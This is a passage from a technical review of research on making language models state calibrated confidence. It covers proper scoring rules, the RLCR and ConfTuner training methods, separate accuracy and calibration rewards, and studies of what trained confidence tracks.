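All three studies found that changing activations in the middle or late layers changes the stated confidence. The probes also consistently detected information about correctness that the models' stated confidence does not reflect, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain all of the overconfidence.

The conflict is over what stated confidence measures. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it measures how well the answer fits the question, in which case "board game" should get less confidence than "politician". Zhao and colleagues did not find this in their test. A model convinced that the answer is "architect" may treat every other answer as wrong, so its stated confidence would depend on what it already believes. That would also fit Kumaran's separate finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model stands by its answer better than it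 predicts whether the answer is right.

The differences between the experiments may matter just as much. Gemma 3 27B is much larger than the other models, and its stated confidence was informative to begin with. Miao and Ungar measured confidence before the model answered, while the other two teams measured it afterwards.

### Why a scoring rule can reward honesty

If a model's internals already contain information about whether its answer is correct, training might get the model to state it. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't encourage this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Scoring the model's stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards it for reporting that confidence accurately.

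To see why, suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term of the second line depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so exaggeration and excessive caution are both penalized.

By itself, this penalty has a loophole. An honest model expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0%, the penalty is zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

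y − (q − y)²

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The 60% answer now earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate mistake earns 0, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. This isn't true of every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than a deliberate mistake.

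Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), to train Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure, each in its own tag. The table compares the RLCR model with the original model and with one rewarded only for right answers. The last two columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

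| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and made the confidence figures much more informative. Calibration error was still large on unfamiliar datasets. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

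Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of the written analysis. Telling the model trained only for accuracy to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to leave the analysis out. In this experiment, training reduced calibration error much more than an instruction to reflect on uncertainty did.

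### Scoring every possible figure

Reinforcement learning scores the one figure that the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead use the probability that the model gives to each possible figure from 0% to 100%. If wᵢ is the probability of writing i%, the loss is

Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the average Brier penalty over all the figures the model might have written. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to p, such as 67% for an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right. The method requires a record of whether each answer was right, but it doesn't require repeated samples to estimate p.

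When Li and colleagues also trained on HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen's error also stayed at 0.13 on GSM8K, so a loss that rewards honesty doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn it.

### One reward or two

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together puts the two goals in conflict. If an overconfident model is right more often when it is more confident, a training step that lowers its confidence can also make correct answers less likely. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which shows what behaviour earns the highest reward but doesn't address how easily training produces it.

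Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Across five sets of maths problems, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128 with separate rewards, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 with RLCR. The advantage is mainly in accuracy, but RLCR's lower accuracy may come partly from having to state confidence. A model trained only for accuracy scored 60.4% when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities, and 57.4% when it had to state its confidence itself.

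Their confidence reward is also not a proper scoring rule, although their proof that the method gives the right confidence assumes one. The reward uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which combines the share of right answers among several attempts with the result of the attempt itself. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, can't tell which attempts are right, and the target weights the two parts equally. The target is then 0.8 for right attempts and 0.3 for wrong ones. Always stating 0.8 gives the smallest average distance, although the model's actual chance of being right is 0.6. With squared distance, the best stated confidence would be 0.6.

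### Figures that the model rarely tries

Another limit of training on self-generated responses is that it can reward a confidence figure only if the model sometimes writes it. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a figure shrinks as the model becomes less likely to state it. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses, the signal to move to another figure is very weak, even when 0.95 is far too high. ConfTuner's loss has the same limit because it weights each figure by its current probability.

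When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The model still stated only a few confidence values, all of them high. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, when Ma and colleagues trained the same model with the same reward on the same collection of problems, AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.753.

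To remedy this, Wang and colleagues propose teaching the model a wider range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.20, so the average over all 50 is still 0.40. The model sees the same number of examples of each target, and it learns to imitate the reasoning only from right responses. Wang and colleagues report that this improved both calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tried.

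Cacioli preregistered a plan to sample ten answers per question and train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli left out every question whose most common answer was wrong, which removed nearly all the low confidence targets. After training on the remaining questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

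In a second experiment, which was not part of the registered plan, Cacioli put those questions back and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model had learned to state almost only 5% or 95% confidence, and these answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. The stated confidences helped separate right answers from wrong ones but were inaccurate as probabilities, and accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli describes the method as transferring the model's self-consistency into words, but the training targets are based on how many answers were right, so computing them requires an answer key. Targets based on agreement alone would have been high for mistakes that the model makes every time.

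Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can also improve ability without improving calibration, so Zhang and colleagues train on measured success rates.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Even successful training may teach a model something other than how to recognise its mistakes. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They compared these predictions with each model's accuracy, measured as the probability it gives to the right option, and with its output consistency, which is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it spreads its choices evenly.

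Accuracy and output consistency differ most when a model reliably makes the same mistake. If it gives 94% probability to one wrong option and 2% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.02 but its output consistency is 0.79.

Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The improvement took different forms, as results for Qwen3.5 9B show:

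| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, close to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on topics left out of training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the medical questions, the trained model was often confident about questions it consistently got wrong. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across all test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions matched consistency instead of accuracy.

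Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn how well they do on particular kinds of questions near the training data, and that elsewhere they learn to rely on how strongly they favour one option, which is information they have for any question. A model can favour a wrong answer as strongly as a right one, so the strength of its preference doesn't reveal confident mistakes. The coat example has the same weakness, since eight of ten responses agreed on the wrong price.

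This could help explain why RLCR's calibration error was seven times higher on unfamiliar datasets than on HotpotQA, but the experiments differ too much to be sure. Damani and colleagues had the model write its confidence, whereas Yax and colleagues used a probe to read the trained confidence from models that had not first reasoned or seen their own answer. Reasoning might expose some mistakes that a model would otherwise make consistently. A test of trained confidence should therefore include topics that were not in the training data, and enough questions to which the model always gives a wrong answer.
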